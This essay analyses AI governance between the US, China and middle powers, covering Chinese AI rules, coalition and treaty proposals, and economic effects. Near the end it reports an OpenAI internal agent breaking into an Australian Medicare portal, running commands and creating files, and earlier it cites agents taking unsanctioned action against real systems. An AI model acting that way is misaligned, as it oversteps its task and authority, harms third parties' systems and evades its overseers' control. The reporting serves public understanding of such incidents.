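The same problem affects domestic regulation. American companies and their allies have long warned that regulation would hand China the lead. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter essay written while China's generative AI rules were still a draft, traces the warning through debates on privacy, antitrust and then AI. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, wanted to wait until something bad happened before regulating AI, because "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

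1. The proposed rule would slow American developers.
2. Chinese developers are close enough behind to overtake them as a result.
3. The Chinese government would not slow its own developers by as much.
4. A Chinese lead would do more harm than the rule would prevent.

The conclusion is that the United States should not adopt the rule. Only the claim about slowing American developers can be checked without looking at China. Even that claim is not obvious, because some rules make companies more inventive. After Congress limited cardholders' liability for fraud in 1974, the payment networks could no longer pass on their losses, and they built a system to detect stolen cards that was one of the first commercial uses of neural networks.

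Whether China would overtake the United States depends on how far behind it is and how strict the rule is. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind. A total American pause would let them catch up in about six months. A testing requirement that delayed each American release by a month would leave the United States five months ahead. A rule that slowed American progress by 10 per cent would take five years to erase the lead, if Chinese developers kept moving at the old American pace. It would take longer if they learn much from American models, because slower American progress would then slow them too. The argument is therefore much stronger against a pause than against most of the rules people use it to oppose.

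Estimates of the gap also go out of date. Navigating AI Risks reported that researchers and investors mostly put Chinese firms well behind, and expected export controls to "all but guarantee" that China would lack the chips for the next generation of models. DeepSeek still released its V3 and R1 models in late 2024 and early 2025. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called their capabilities over-hyped, but said DeepSeek might come closer if it had as much compute as it wanted.

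The claim that a Chinese lead would be worse than the harm the rule prevents is partly a value judgement. It also depends on what the Chinese government would do with a lead, and on whether anyone would control the AI that produced it. It is easier to check whether Beijing restrains its own developers, because its rules are public.

### What China requires of its own developers

China regulates AI through separate rules for different kinds of service, and a company may have to follow several at once. The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and cover news feeds, search rankings and the software that dispatches delivery riders. The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), as translated by DigiChina, require companies to explain roughly how the algorithm works and to let users switch off personalised recommendations. They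 also bar companies from exploiting users' habits to charge them unfair prices. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm within ten working days of launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinates enforcement with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or about $1,500 to $15,000.

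Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, speech, music, images and virtual people, followed in January 2023. 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that the rules apply both to companies that supply the underlying technology and to those that run the service. Both have to file their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. The rules also require labels on the content and checks on users' identities. The CAC enforces them with the industry and police ministries.

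The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) come closest to regulating the model itself. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, guard against discrimination and uphold "Core Socialist Values". If a service produces illegal content, its provider must stop generating it, correct the model (for example, by retraining it) and tell the regulators. Inspectors can require providers to explain their training data and algorithms. Here too, services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The seven agencies that issued the measures can suspend a service that refuses to comply, and the CAC can have foreign services blocked.

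In March 2025 the government added the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which require a visible label and another in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for both, and regulators supervise them.

China's newest rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover AI that imitates a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as companion apps. The law firm Latham & Watkins summarises them in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Providers may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to minors, or encourage emotional dependence in anyone. They must contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user seems likely to commit suicide. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind users who show signs of addiction how long they have been talking. They must also submit a safety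 assessment to the provincial internet regulator before launch, and another when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that they have done so. Five agencies enforce the rules, with fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) where someone's life or health has been harmed. Customer service bots, work assistants and question-answering services are exempt.

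Schmidt's claim was therefore wrong as a general description of China. The fines are trivial for a company the size of Alibaba, but an order to suspend a popular service is a serious penalty. Beijing has also been willing to accept large losses. Its 2021 crackdown on technology companies wiped out about $1 trillion of their market value, according to Navigating AI Risks.

### How far these rules reach frontier risks

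Someone who opposes a particular American rule could accept all this and still object that China has no equivalent. For rules about frontier models, that is often true. China's 2023 generative AI measures exempt companies that develop and use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not apply to a Chinese developer that trained the most capable model in the world and used it only to automate its own research.

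The two countries also differ in what triggers a filing. A Chinese company files if its service might influence public opinion. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, an American company had to report a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations.

Frontier risks do appear in Chinese technical standards. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote a standard from TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, under which providers should be cautious with models that can deceive humans, self-replicate or modify themselves. The quoted passage specifies no test. According to Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, the committee also mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons in 2024 but removed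 the mention in a later draft. CAICT, a state-linked research institute, does test models on hazardous chemicals, though it first listed them as a type of forbidden content alongside gambling and pornography.

One set of rules from spring 2026 may apply earlier in development. Han Kun (2026), a Chinese law firm, reports that ten government departments issued measures requiring organisations to set up ethics committees if their AI work may pose ethical risks. Some projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need review by outside experts. Because the duty depends on ethical risk, a company might have to review a model that it never releases. It is unclear whether the committees will examine loss of control or weapons risks, because the high-risk category mostly covers psychological and physical effects on users.

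### Where the two governments' positions overlap

Siddiqui and colleagues compared the two countries' positions by reading 44 official and corporate documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in the original languages. They collected the documents in April 2024, tagged 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed, and graded how closely the two sides agreed. Two researchers graded each topic separately and settled differences by discussion.

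| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Fragility in unusual conditions; bias; unexplainable models; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
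| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or compute; liability; pilot schemes |

The two countries agree strongly on measures that few governments would oppose. Their agreement is weak on liability and limits on compute, which could constrain developers much more. Even where agreement is graded moderate, their purposes sometimes differ. American evaluations test whether a model makes a biological weapon easier to build than it would be with the internet alone, while Chinese ones mostly test whether the model will produce prohibited text. Officials from the two countries could therefore agree on "model evaluations" and then run tests with little in common.

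The study is also out of date, more so for the United States than for China. Executive agencies supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from Biden's order. Siddiqui and colleagues finished their research before Trump rescinded the order, and they expected the broad American interests in standards and export controls to survive. They recommend that the two governments discuss how to test for dangerous capabilities and how to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. They would leave ordinary product safety standards to technical bodies.

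Wasil and Durgin had earlier collected public statements by officials and leading experts in both countries. They found, for example, computer scientists at Peking University warning that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default be catastrophic. But they searched specifically for statements acknowledging extreme risks, so their collection shows that such views exist in both countries, but not how common they are.

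Werbach's more recent expert essay, *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025), doesn't attempt a systematic count. He still sees a shared interest in preventing frontier systems from acting in ways their creators did not intend, and also in supporting open-weight models, setting technical standards for assessments, and experimenting with new forms of regulation. But agreement between Washington and Beijing isn't always good for others. American immigration officers are expanding their use of facial recognition, and Werbach suggests the two governments might cooperate in resisting limits on this kind of surveillance.

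### What outsiders can learn about Chinese policy

A foreign analyst can read Chinese rules, often in translation, but has much more trouble finding out why they changed or how strictly officials enforce them. When the CAC finalised its rules on recommendation algorithms, it dropped a ban on discriminatory user labels and added an article against monopolistic behaviour. DigiChina's sensible guess is that the new article reflects the market regulator joining as a co-author. To explain a similar change in Washington, an analyst could look for a hearing transcript or ask a staff member. The removal of biological weapons from the TC260 draft is also hard to interpret, since officials could have been unworried or planning to deal with the issue elsewhere.

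Even simple facts need checking. Latham & Watkins dates the ethics review measures to 20 March 2026, while Han Kun dates them to 2 April, perhaps because one firm uses the signing date and the other the publication date.

These difficulties make an hour of work on China less productive, but they also mean that few people can do the work, which makes those who can more valuable. Someone who doesn't read Chinese doesn't need to become a specialist. They can identify which claims about China their advice depends on and ask a specialist about those.

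Analysts who study both countries can mistakenly treat each government as one actor. The American position changed between 2024 and 2025. As Werbach describes it, Biden's administration saw AI as a race it could lead but not necessarily win, whereas Trump's treats winning as the goal. Republicans also disagree among themselves. Some in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI laws, while Senator Josh Hawley has proposed making AI providers liable for harm.

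Chinese institutions also differ from one another, although outsiders see less of their disagreements. Siddiqui and colleagues describe two draft AI laws by Chinese scholars, one of which would create a central AI administration while the other would rely on existing agencies. So far the CAC has coordinated most of the rules, and its background as an internet regulator may help explain why they focus on content. A rule on training runs written by the science ministry might look quite different.

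## The case that other states can influence how frontier models are built

A government with no frontier developer has to deal with models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax", in the words of Schwab and colleagues. It can still try to change how those companies train their models through law and the Brussels effect. It can also use political means, such as trying to persuade Washington and Beijing, proposing treaties, forming a coalition with other governments to put pressure on both, or helping the two rivals check each other's claims.

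### Persuasion and red lines

Persuasion takes fewer resources than a government's other options, and it could work if the United States and China would each gain from restraint but haven't recognised it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses game theory to examine the assumption that a state harms its own interests by pausing work on superintelligence, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. If that is right, diplomats from countries such as Canada or Japan would need good evidence more than leverage.

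States seeking limits on superintelligence would have some public support. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for such a prohibition. The month before, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The outcome of a race to superintelligence also depends on what each government believes about the risk. A government that expects to control superintelligence has little to fear from winning, so diplomats would have to change that belief first. Its officials may trust their own scientists more than another country's diplomats.

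Treaty campaigns often ask for "red lines", limits that no developer or AI system may cross, and advocates have taken this call to the United Nations. Many of them accept that the UN can't force a major power to comply, but they want an agreed text ready for when a crisis makes AI urgent. Researchers at Chatham House, whose work Schwab and colleagues summarise, think meaningful coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. If they are right, drafting red lines now is useful preparation but won't change how anyone trains a model before such a crisis.

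Domestic law offers little to build on so far. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions address what people do with AI systems nearly four times as often as what the systems can do. A ban on using AI to defraud pensioners, for instance, doesn't stop a developer from training the same model, whereas a ban on models that can copy themselves to other computers would. Schwab and colleagues think that middle powers acting individually can't write treaties that bind frontier companies, but could build the systems needed to make those treaties work, such as incident reporting.

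### A coalition to stop both superpowers

Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have proposed a much more forceful approach. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* argues that middle powers can't compete in a race to superintelligence, and that none can stop it alone. If they do nothing, each may have to ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty, a strategy called "Vassal's Wager" in the paper. Even a well-meaning winner could lose control of its AI, which could then kill everyone. Most middle powers therefore have an interest in stopping all the contestants, including their own ally.

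The coalition's agreement takes effect once its signatories account for at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population, and no superpower has to be among them. Before then, governments can sign to show each other that they are willing, without yet provoking the superpowers or paying much. The population condition is harder for rich countries to meet. The EU produces roughly 16 per cent of world GDP but has less than 6 per cent of the world's people. The EU and India together would meet both conditions. Without India, the EU would need about six more countries with populations the size of Brazil's.

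The coalition demands that everyone accept a verification framework, such as the training limits and chip monitoring in the MIRI treaty. Unlike that treaty, the coalition's plan is meant for a world where neither the United States nor China has agreed to anything.

Members apply pressure in stages:

1. They restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
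2. If a non-member pursues more dangerous research outside the framework, they tighten those controls and add targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then full economic isolation.
3. In extreme cases they may claim a right of self-defence, because the agreement treats the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack.

The agreement would fix each red line and its penalty in advance, so a superpower could predict the response to each step. All members would act together, so no single member would face all the retaliation. As the coalition grew, staying outside would become more damaging. Eventually either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the one left outside would face isolation from the rest of the world.

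The paper concedes that these measures depart significantly from established custom and that the plan depends on timing. If enough countries join early, diplomatic and economic pressure may suffice. But once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory, and even complete isolation might not stop it.

Alex Amadori, a co-author, answered a critic who raised this problem. He said he would be surprised if governments could form the coalition quickly enough to avoid ever using its penalties. He thought that even if it formed late, economic measures might slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence. The critic also pointed out that the United States could press members one at a time and reward those who left early. Amadori agreed that the first version had not addressed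 this. He suggested heavy penalties for leaving, but thought the coalition would ultimately need leaders who were deeply convinced of the danger.

That means the plan still depends on persuasion, but of a different audience. It also leaves prospective signatories exposed before the agreement takes effect, since Washington could threaten them while the coalition had no penalties of its own. Some country would still have to sign first. Gabriel Alfour, another co-author, thinks a single G20 country could once have made a ban its priority, but that one country leading alone is now "quite unconceivable".

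Another coalition plan, *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, recommends that France, Britain, the EU or any other willing states form an early coalition with open membership and announce deterrence thresholds that are "ambiguous but justifiable". Ambiguity makes it harder for a developer to work right up to the limit. But it also makes it easier for a nervous member to decide that nobody has crossed the limit yet, which fixed penalties are supposed to prevent.

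A coalition could also ask for much less than a halt. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* accepts that the United States will probably lead and suggests that other countries keep enough economic and military leverage to ensure that American superintelligence refuses to crush them. They would build factories, robots and semiconductor plants, which become more valuable alongside powerful AI, and those with nuclear weapons would preserve their ability to retaliate. In the meantime, they could demand to see the model specs (the documents that set out how a model should behave) of powerful AI used by the American government, and argue that military AI should obey international law.

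Washington could grant these requests without giving up its lead, so they seem more achievable than a halt. Compliance would be harder to check, though. A foreign government could read a published spec, but it would need access to the model and better tests than anyone has now to know whether training had made the model follow the spec.

### Brokering between rivals

Neither the United States nor China wants the other's inspectors in its data centres, so a third country might check whether both are keeping a deal. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) offers a theory of why some middle powers could gain influence this way.

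The theory starts with the opacity of AI models. Even someone with full access to a model's parameters may not know why it produced a particular answer. Tools that explain models after the fact can contradict one another about the same output. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons to keep details secret. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as audits, certification and required disclosures, much as drug regulators approve medicines based on trials without always knowing how the medicines work. Tran argues that this gives influence to whoever runs trusted procedures. When the great powers can't credibly verify each other's capabilities or commitments, "technological swing states", which have technical skill and ties to both sides, can mediate and certify.

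Tran examines three of these states:

- **South Korea** delays and hedges. It is the second-largest chip producer and sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024, but it is also an American ally. After the United States tightened its chip controls in 2022 and 2023, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their Chinese factories. In mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them.
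- **Singapore** aligns selectively. It works with the United States, China and the EU on separate tasks, and hosts cables and data centres that much of South-East Asia relies on. Industry groups have used its Model AI Governance Framework, first issued in 2019, as a template.
- **India** tries to change what the negotiations are about. At the G20 summit it hosted in 2023, it moved the discussion from precaution and security towards development and inclusion, and later negotiations kept some of that language.

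These are real forms of influence, but none of the three cases involves a country checking American claims for China or Chinese claims for the United States. South Korea won an exemption for its own companies, and its bargaining power came from memory chips, which have little to do with the opacity of AI models. Singapore's framework has spread among companies and neighbouring states, but Tran gives no example of Washington or Beijing accepting a Singaporean certificate for the other's frontier model. India's success at the G20 might make restraint harder, since it moved attention away from precaution. That matters for the Conjecture and ControlAI plan because it would struggle to reach its population threshold without India.

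Tran presents the three cases as selected examples, offers no complete causal theory, and doesn't assume that the governments followed a deliberate strategy. The paper also leaves out the EU, Canada, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, so it can't show whether countries in a similar position failed to gain influence.

The opacity argument also has a gap, because if nobody can tell from a model's parameters what it will do, a Singaporean auditor can't either. An auditor could certify that a company ran certain tests, or that the chips in a data centre did what their owner declared, but only if Washington and Beijing allowed access. A broker's advantage is that the two sides might let it see things they would hide from each other.

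Singapore has shown that it can bring relevant researchers together. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists researchers from Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, Huawei and Ant Group, along with one from Japan's AI Safety Institute. It is meant to encourage investment in AI safety research. A network like this could help future inspectors agree on methods, but the document sets out research priorities and doesn't require anyone to give inspectors access to a data centre.

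Britain has gone further on the technical side. Schwab and colleagues report that its AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A public body outside the United States and China can therefore find things that matter to developers. However, almost every evaluation body in Schwab and colleagues' sample was set up without the power to act on its findings.

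### The early debate about the EU

In 2022 and 2023, people worried about advanced AI argued over whether to work on EU policy at all. Much of the debate took place in the effective altruism community, which tries to find where money and careers do the most good. The EU was then drafting its AI Act, and by one estimate only about five people from that community worked full-time on EU AI governance.

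Supporters of work on the EU AI Act expected companies and other governments to adopt EU rules through the Brussels effect. They thought the Act's legal concepts could shape industry practice for 15 to 30 years, so advocates had a rare chance to influence them while they were being written. They also expected participants to gain experience and contacts for later work, and thought EU citizens would find it easier to get influential jobs in Brussels than in Washington.

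Sceptics replied that Europe had few leading AI projects and almost no say over military research. They argued that the law would come too late to matter if transformative AI arrived within about five years, and that EU rules might slow American companies more than Chinese ones, which sold less in Europe. They also warned that turning AI safety into a policy issue could politicise it, as had happened with climate change and tobacco.

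*EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories* tried to identify when each side would be right. It used the legal scholar Anu Bradford's five conditions for the Brussels effect: the EU wants to regulate, its market is large enough, its institutions have the capacity, the targets of regulation can't easily move away, and companies can't cheaply make a separate version for Europe. All five would hold if private companies improved AI gradually. Three would fail if governments and a few companies raced towards a sudden breakthrough. The breakthrough would be worth more than access to the European market, EU institutions would lack the power to intervene, and developers would move away or lose to competitors that did.

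Since then, the factors that the two scenarios grouped together have not all occurred together. Progress has been fast and the race intense, but companies still develop the leading models and sell them widely. Singapore AISI estimates that revenue from frontier models grew by more than 400 per cent in a year, so companies have more to lose by leaving a large market than the race scenario assumed. The post's author had acknowledged in a comment that a better analysis would separate these factors.

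The supporters were right that the law was open to influence. In early 2022 general-purpose AI had only just appeared in the draft, and the final Act has a set of duties for it. No one knows yet whether the Act's concepts will last 15 years. The sceptics' warning about politicisation also looks right, if Leicht's account of Washington is accurate. The prediction that companies wouldn't make a separate version for Europe is still in dispute. Schwab and colleagues cite one argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the full paperwork. They cite another that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, which would be expensive to customise for each market.

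### Leicht's criticism

The most thorough attack on this approach is *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, published in January 2026 by Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment. Leicht argues that safety advocates outside the United States and China should give up trying to influence frontier development. He thinks their efforts don't work, damage their reputation and occupy people who could do more useful work.

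Leicht argues that attempts by other states to influence how frontier models are built don't work, and points to repeated delays in enforcing the EU's AI Act. He considers the safety chapter of its code of practice well designed, but expects any developer that finds a requirement too annoying to enlist the American government against it. He also sees no way that Washington would let other countries dictate what it does on AI, whether through red lines or a treaty.

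He expects the approach to become less effective over time. He thinks foreign regulation of technology companies works best when mid-level officials negotiate it before politicians and the public take notice. The EU's data protection law benefited from this, but AI is now a prominent issue, and the American government watches closely for foreign rules on its companies. He doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome such rules.

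Leicht calls the Conjecture and ControlAI paper "admirably honest" about what it would take to stop superintelligence from outside, and takes those requirements as evidence that it can't be done. Any member could gain a great deal by defecting, and the plan has no off-ramps. Amadori answers that members need deep conviction and penalties for leaving. This addresses the incentive to defect but gives no reason to expect the conviction. MIRI partly answers the feasibility objection by arguing that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could restrain superintelligence projects even if some countries never joined. But such a coalition would probably need the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

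Schwab and colleagues took up Leicht's criticism. They thought the published record couldn't settle it, because existing surveys listed laws but not the duties those laws imposed, so they examined the individual provisions. Their results partly support him, since only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. But sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, which shows that governments are still trying to regulate these models. These results don't show whether developers have changed anything in response.

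Leicht thinks that trying to constrain the United States from outside does harm. American safety advocates now have to defend themselves against the charge of importing "European-style" regulation. Organisations that announced such plans also made treaties harder to get by alerting likely opponents. In their own countries, advocates seem to want to use limited national influence for a global mission. Some European advocates, for example, have been reluctant to support building data centres and frontier models in Europe because they fear adding another competitor to the race.

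The implicit reply in the Conjecture and ControlAI paper is that preventing superintelligence is in a middle power's national interest, since the alternative is extinction or dependence on the winner. Leicht anticipates this and answers that, even if it's true, nobody has had much success convincing others of it. But he gives little direct evidence of the harm in Washington, such as an example of a bill failing because of its European associations. He also says the perception he fears most, of a movement trying to get around American voters, hasn't yet spread. The polling on superintelligence suggests that ordinary Americans, at least, still support strict limits.

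Safety advocates have limited money and staff, and Leicht would rather they helped governments prepare for AI built in other countries than tried to influence how it is built. Preparing includes defending against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI, and protecting economies whose income might flow to American companies. He adds that a reputation for putting global aims first makes advocates less credible on these subjects, so organisations can't simply do both.

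The trade-off may be smaller than Leicht suggests. In Forethought's plan, a strong industrial base protects a country's economy and also gives it something to bargain with over how American AI behaves, so the same analyst could usefully work on both. Leicht wants some organisations to keep pursuing global rules, partly so that newer groups can publicly disagree with them. In the forum post *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers*, a Canadian reader was largely receptive and asked for examples of the change he recommends. In the discussion that followed, a participant working in Nigeria also thought he was largely correct, but said that countries like Nigeria first had to join the talks where others were making the rules.

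### Why Leicht still wants people to study middle powers

Leicht rejects one theory of how middle powers matter, but he argues for paying them more attention. He accepts that some of them could affect frontier development. Countries with important positions in the chip supply chain have "real leverage", he writes, and might try to halt AI development if they felt threatened enough. He thinks this would be economically suicidal and dangerous for everyone, so he wants analysts to help these governments before they become desperate. Analysts who studied only the United States and China could miss that danger until it was too late to help.

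He also allows that a middle power might become strong enough to affect how others develop AI if it pursued its own interests successfully. In a later interview with Tom Reed, he proposed that a group of allied democracies build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what Brookings expects the five big American owners of compute to spend in 2026. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from Oxford, also favours a joint project and cites CERN and Airbus as precedents.

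Others think this is the wrong kind of strength to seek. Forethought doubts that middle powers could catch up with the United States. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, considers AI independence unattainable and recommends partnerships built on complementary strengths instead. If a joint project succeeded, its members would have frontier developers to license and inspect, as the United States and China do now, but they would also be in the race that Conjecture and ControlAI want them to stop.

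## The case from effects and representation in the rest of the world

Two arguments for studying other countries hold even if every plan in the previous section fails and no government outside the United States and China has any say in how companies build frontier models. The first is that those governments still decide much of how AI affects their own people, and their mistakes can cause trouble abroad. The second is that people who live with AI should help make its rules.

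### The awareness gap

In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht makes the argument from effects mainly to American readers. He disagrees with the view that the world will be fine if Washington and Beijing get their policies right. Middle powers, by which he means roughly the G20 without the United States and China, may not play the part others expect of them, because their leaders underestimate how fast AI is improving. He calls this the awareness gap.

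Leicht's main evidence is the quiet reception of the Biden administration's diffusion framework, a rule that sorted countries into three tiers and limited exports of advanced chips to the lower ones. The rule put India in the second tier and split the EU between tiers, yet he saw no meaningful public reaction. His one exception is the United Arab Emirates, which had money for chips and energy to run them, and negotiated a deal that was part of why the Trump administration rescinded the rule. But silence is only weak evidence that governments were ignorant, because they might have objected in private or waited for a new president to drop the rule.

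Leicht thinks the gap, if he is right about it, could lead to dependence on a rival power, attempts to obstruct AI, and economies that lose jobs without gaining anything to tax.

### Dependence on a rival power

A government that underestimates AI has little reason to buy chips, negotiate access to models or build data centres. By the time its companies and ministries badly want AI, it has no equipment and no time to bargain. China then offers to install the infrastructure quickly, and the country accepts terms that tie it to Chinese suppliers.

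Leicht cites the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, as a precedent. Some governments accepted ruinous terms because the alternatives, such as IMF support, came with conditions that were politically too hard to meet. He argues that China was good at matching desperate customers with its own ability to build, but doesn't claim that the programme was a master plan.

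This account would be wrong if late starters could still buy American AI on ordinary terms, if China had too few chips to spare, or if customers could switch suppliers easily. A chip shortage is plausible, since China has perhaps a tenth of the world's AI compute. A ministry that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers can also replace that model much more easily than a country can replace a port.

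An analyst would also have to check whether the customers were unaware. A well-informed government might buy from China to avoid depending on the United States. That would worry Washington just as much, but raising awareness wouldn't prevent it.

### Attempts to obstruct AI

A government that sees other countries gaining from AI while its own falls behind may decide that its best option is to slow everyone down. The Netherlands or the EU could restrict exports of ASML's lithography machines. Many countries could adopt rules that delay the use of AI, so that developers would earn less abroad and investors would put less money into the next models. Leicht thinks some already combative governments might even sanction labs or sabotage data centres.

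The regulatory route works only if investors are counting on foreign sales. Leicht accepts that the American and Chinese home markets might be enough to sustain progress, though with less ambitious investment. If several governments fell behind and responded by subsidising AI or buying more of it, that would be evidence against the whole mechanism.

It is also unclear that governments would obstruct AI out of ignorance. A finance minister who understood that AI would shrink the country's tax revenue might have more reason to obstruct it than one who hadn't noticed. Leicht expects better-informed governments to bargain for access instead, but they would do so only if somebody offered them a worthwhile deal.

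Strictly speaking, this mechanism doesn't belong in an argument meant to hold even if other states have no influence over how models are built, because a state that can withhold ASML's machines has some influence. Conjecture and ControlAI, which want middle powers to stop superintelligence, would see that leverage as a reason for hope.

### Jobs lost without a tax base

The economic mechanism depends least on influencing developers. AI replaces workers whose jobs can be done from anywhere, such as customer service agents. Their government used to tax their wages, but that money goes instead to a developer in another country. The government then has less revenue just as more people need support. If the country has been slow to adopt AI, it doesn't get the cheaper goods and services that might soften the loss. The United States is in a better position because it can tax the developers and gets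 the technology by default.

A hypothetical example shows where the damage would be worst. Suppose 100,000 customer service agents each earn $20,000 a year. Their wages total $2 billion, and their government takes a quarter of that, $500 million, in tax. An American company then offers an AI service that does the same work for $400 million, and the agents find no other jobs.

If the agents worked for companies in their own country, those companies would save $1.6 billion. A government that could tax that saving at 25% would recover $400 million of the $500 million it lost, leaving it $100 million short before paying any unemployment benefit. If the agents worked for companies abroad, the savings would be abroad too, and the government would lose the whole $500 million. Countries that sell office work to foreigners therefore stand to lose much more than countries that do it for themselves.

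The forecast could be wrong if displaced workers move into other taxed jobs, as they often have after earlier waves of automation. It could also be wrong if governments make up the lost revenue by taxing the savings or the sale of AI services, even though they can't tax the developer's profits. The forecast would look right if income tax receipts fell in countries with large outsourcing industries, payments to foreign AI companies rose, and no other revenue made up the difference.

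Leicht fears that the effects of an economic collapse would spread to other countries through migration, populism or aggression. He cites the fall of the Weimar Republic and recent Russian aggression as warnings about countries that lose status quickly. Two examples can't show how likely such aggression is, since other countries have declined without attacking anyone.

He also argues that this is a problem for the United States. Governments that don't understand how much they will need AI won't make lasting concessions to get it, so they will be harder to recruit into a stable bloc. He compares this to selling Nvidia shares in 2015, when few buyers would have paid a price that reflected their future value.

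### Adoption as the contest these countries can win

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), co-written by Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, argues that even if middle powers can't win the race to build frontier AI, they "can compete and even lead" in using it well. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's summary, middle powers have an advantage over the least developed countries because they have working economies and bureaucracies to transform. They also don't have to spend resources on a race they were never going to win.

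The paper leaves countries that import AI with hard problems. They need contracts and technical arrangements that guarantee access to it, and public institutions that can use it. They need to find a bottleneck in the AI economy that is valuable enough to protect their finances. They also need a way to support citizens when income moves from workers to owners of capital, and from their own economies to the countries where companies build AI.

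In the customer service example, adoption determines who gets the $1.6 billion. A country whose own companies use AI well keeps the savings and can tax them, even though it loses the same jobs. But adoption does much less for a country whose customers are abroad, because those customers can adopt AI themselves. Such a country would have to find something else to sell, which is presumably why the paper includes a question about bottlenecks.

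"Race" is a slightly misleading word, because Japan's hospitals don't get worse at using AI when Canada's improve. Countries do compete for bottlenecks, since a position in the supply chain is valuable only if few others hold it. Advice about bottlenecks therefore can't work for every middle power at once.

### The Medicare breach

Leicht's mechanisms are mostly forecasts, but an AI agent from an American company has already broken into another government's computer system. In June 2026, OpenAI asked the agent, an internal model without the public models' usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

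The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

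| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline | 88 |
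| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 days of the 92-day delay before the Prime Minister's office knew, and the Australian government for nine. Only OpenAI, or a government with power over it, could have contained the agent or ensured that the company spoke up sooner. But Australia could have replaced an ageing portal and had a better procedure for an email like this one. Services Australia rated the incident as low impact and had not contacted the AI Safety Institute when the minister's office asked about it.

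Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Australia's Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The case matters more as a test of how a country without a frontier developer handles an incident caused by a model developed abroad. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about similar incidents.

### What the Australian parliament could compel

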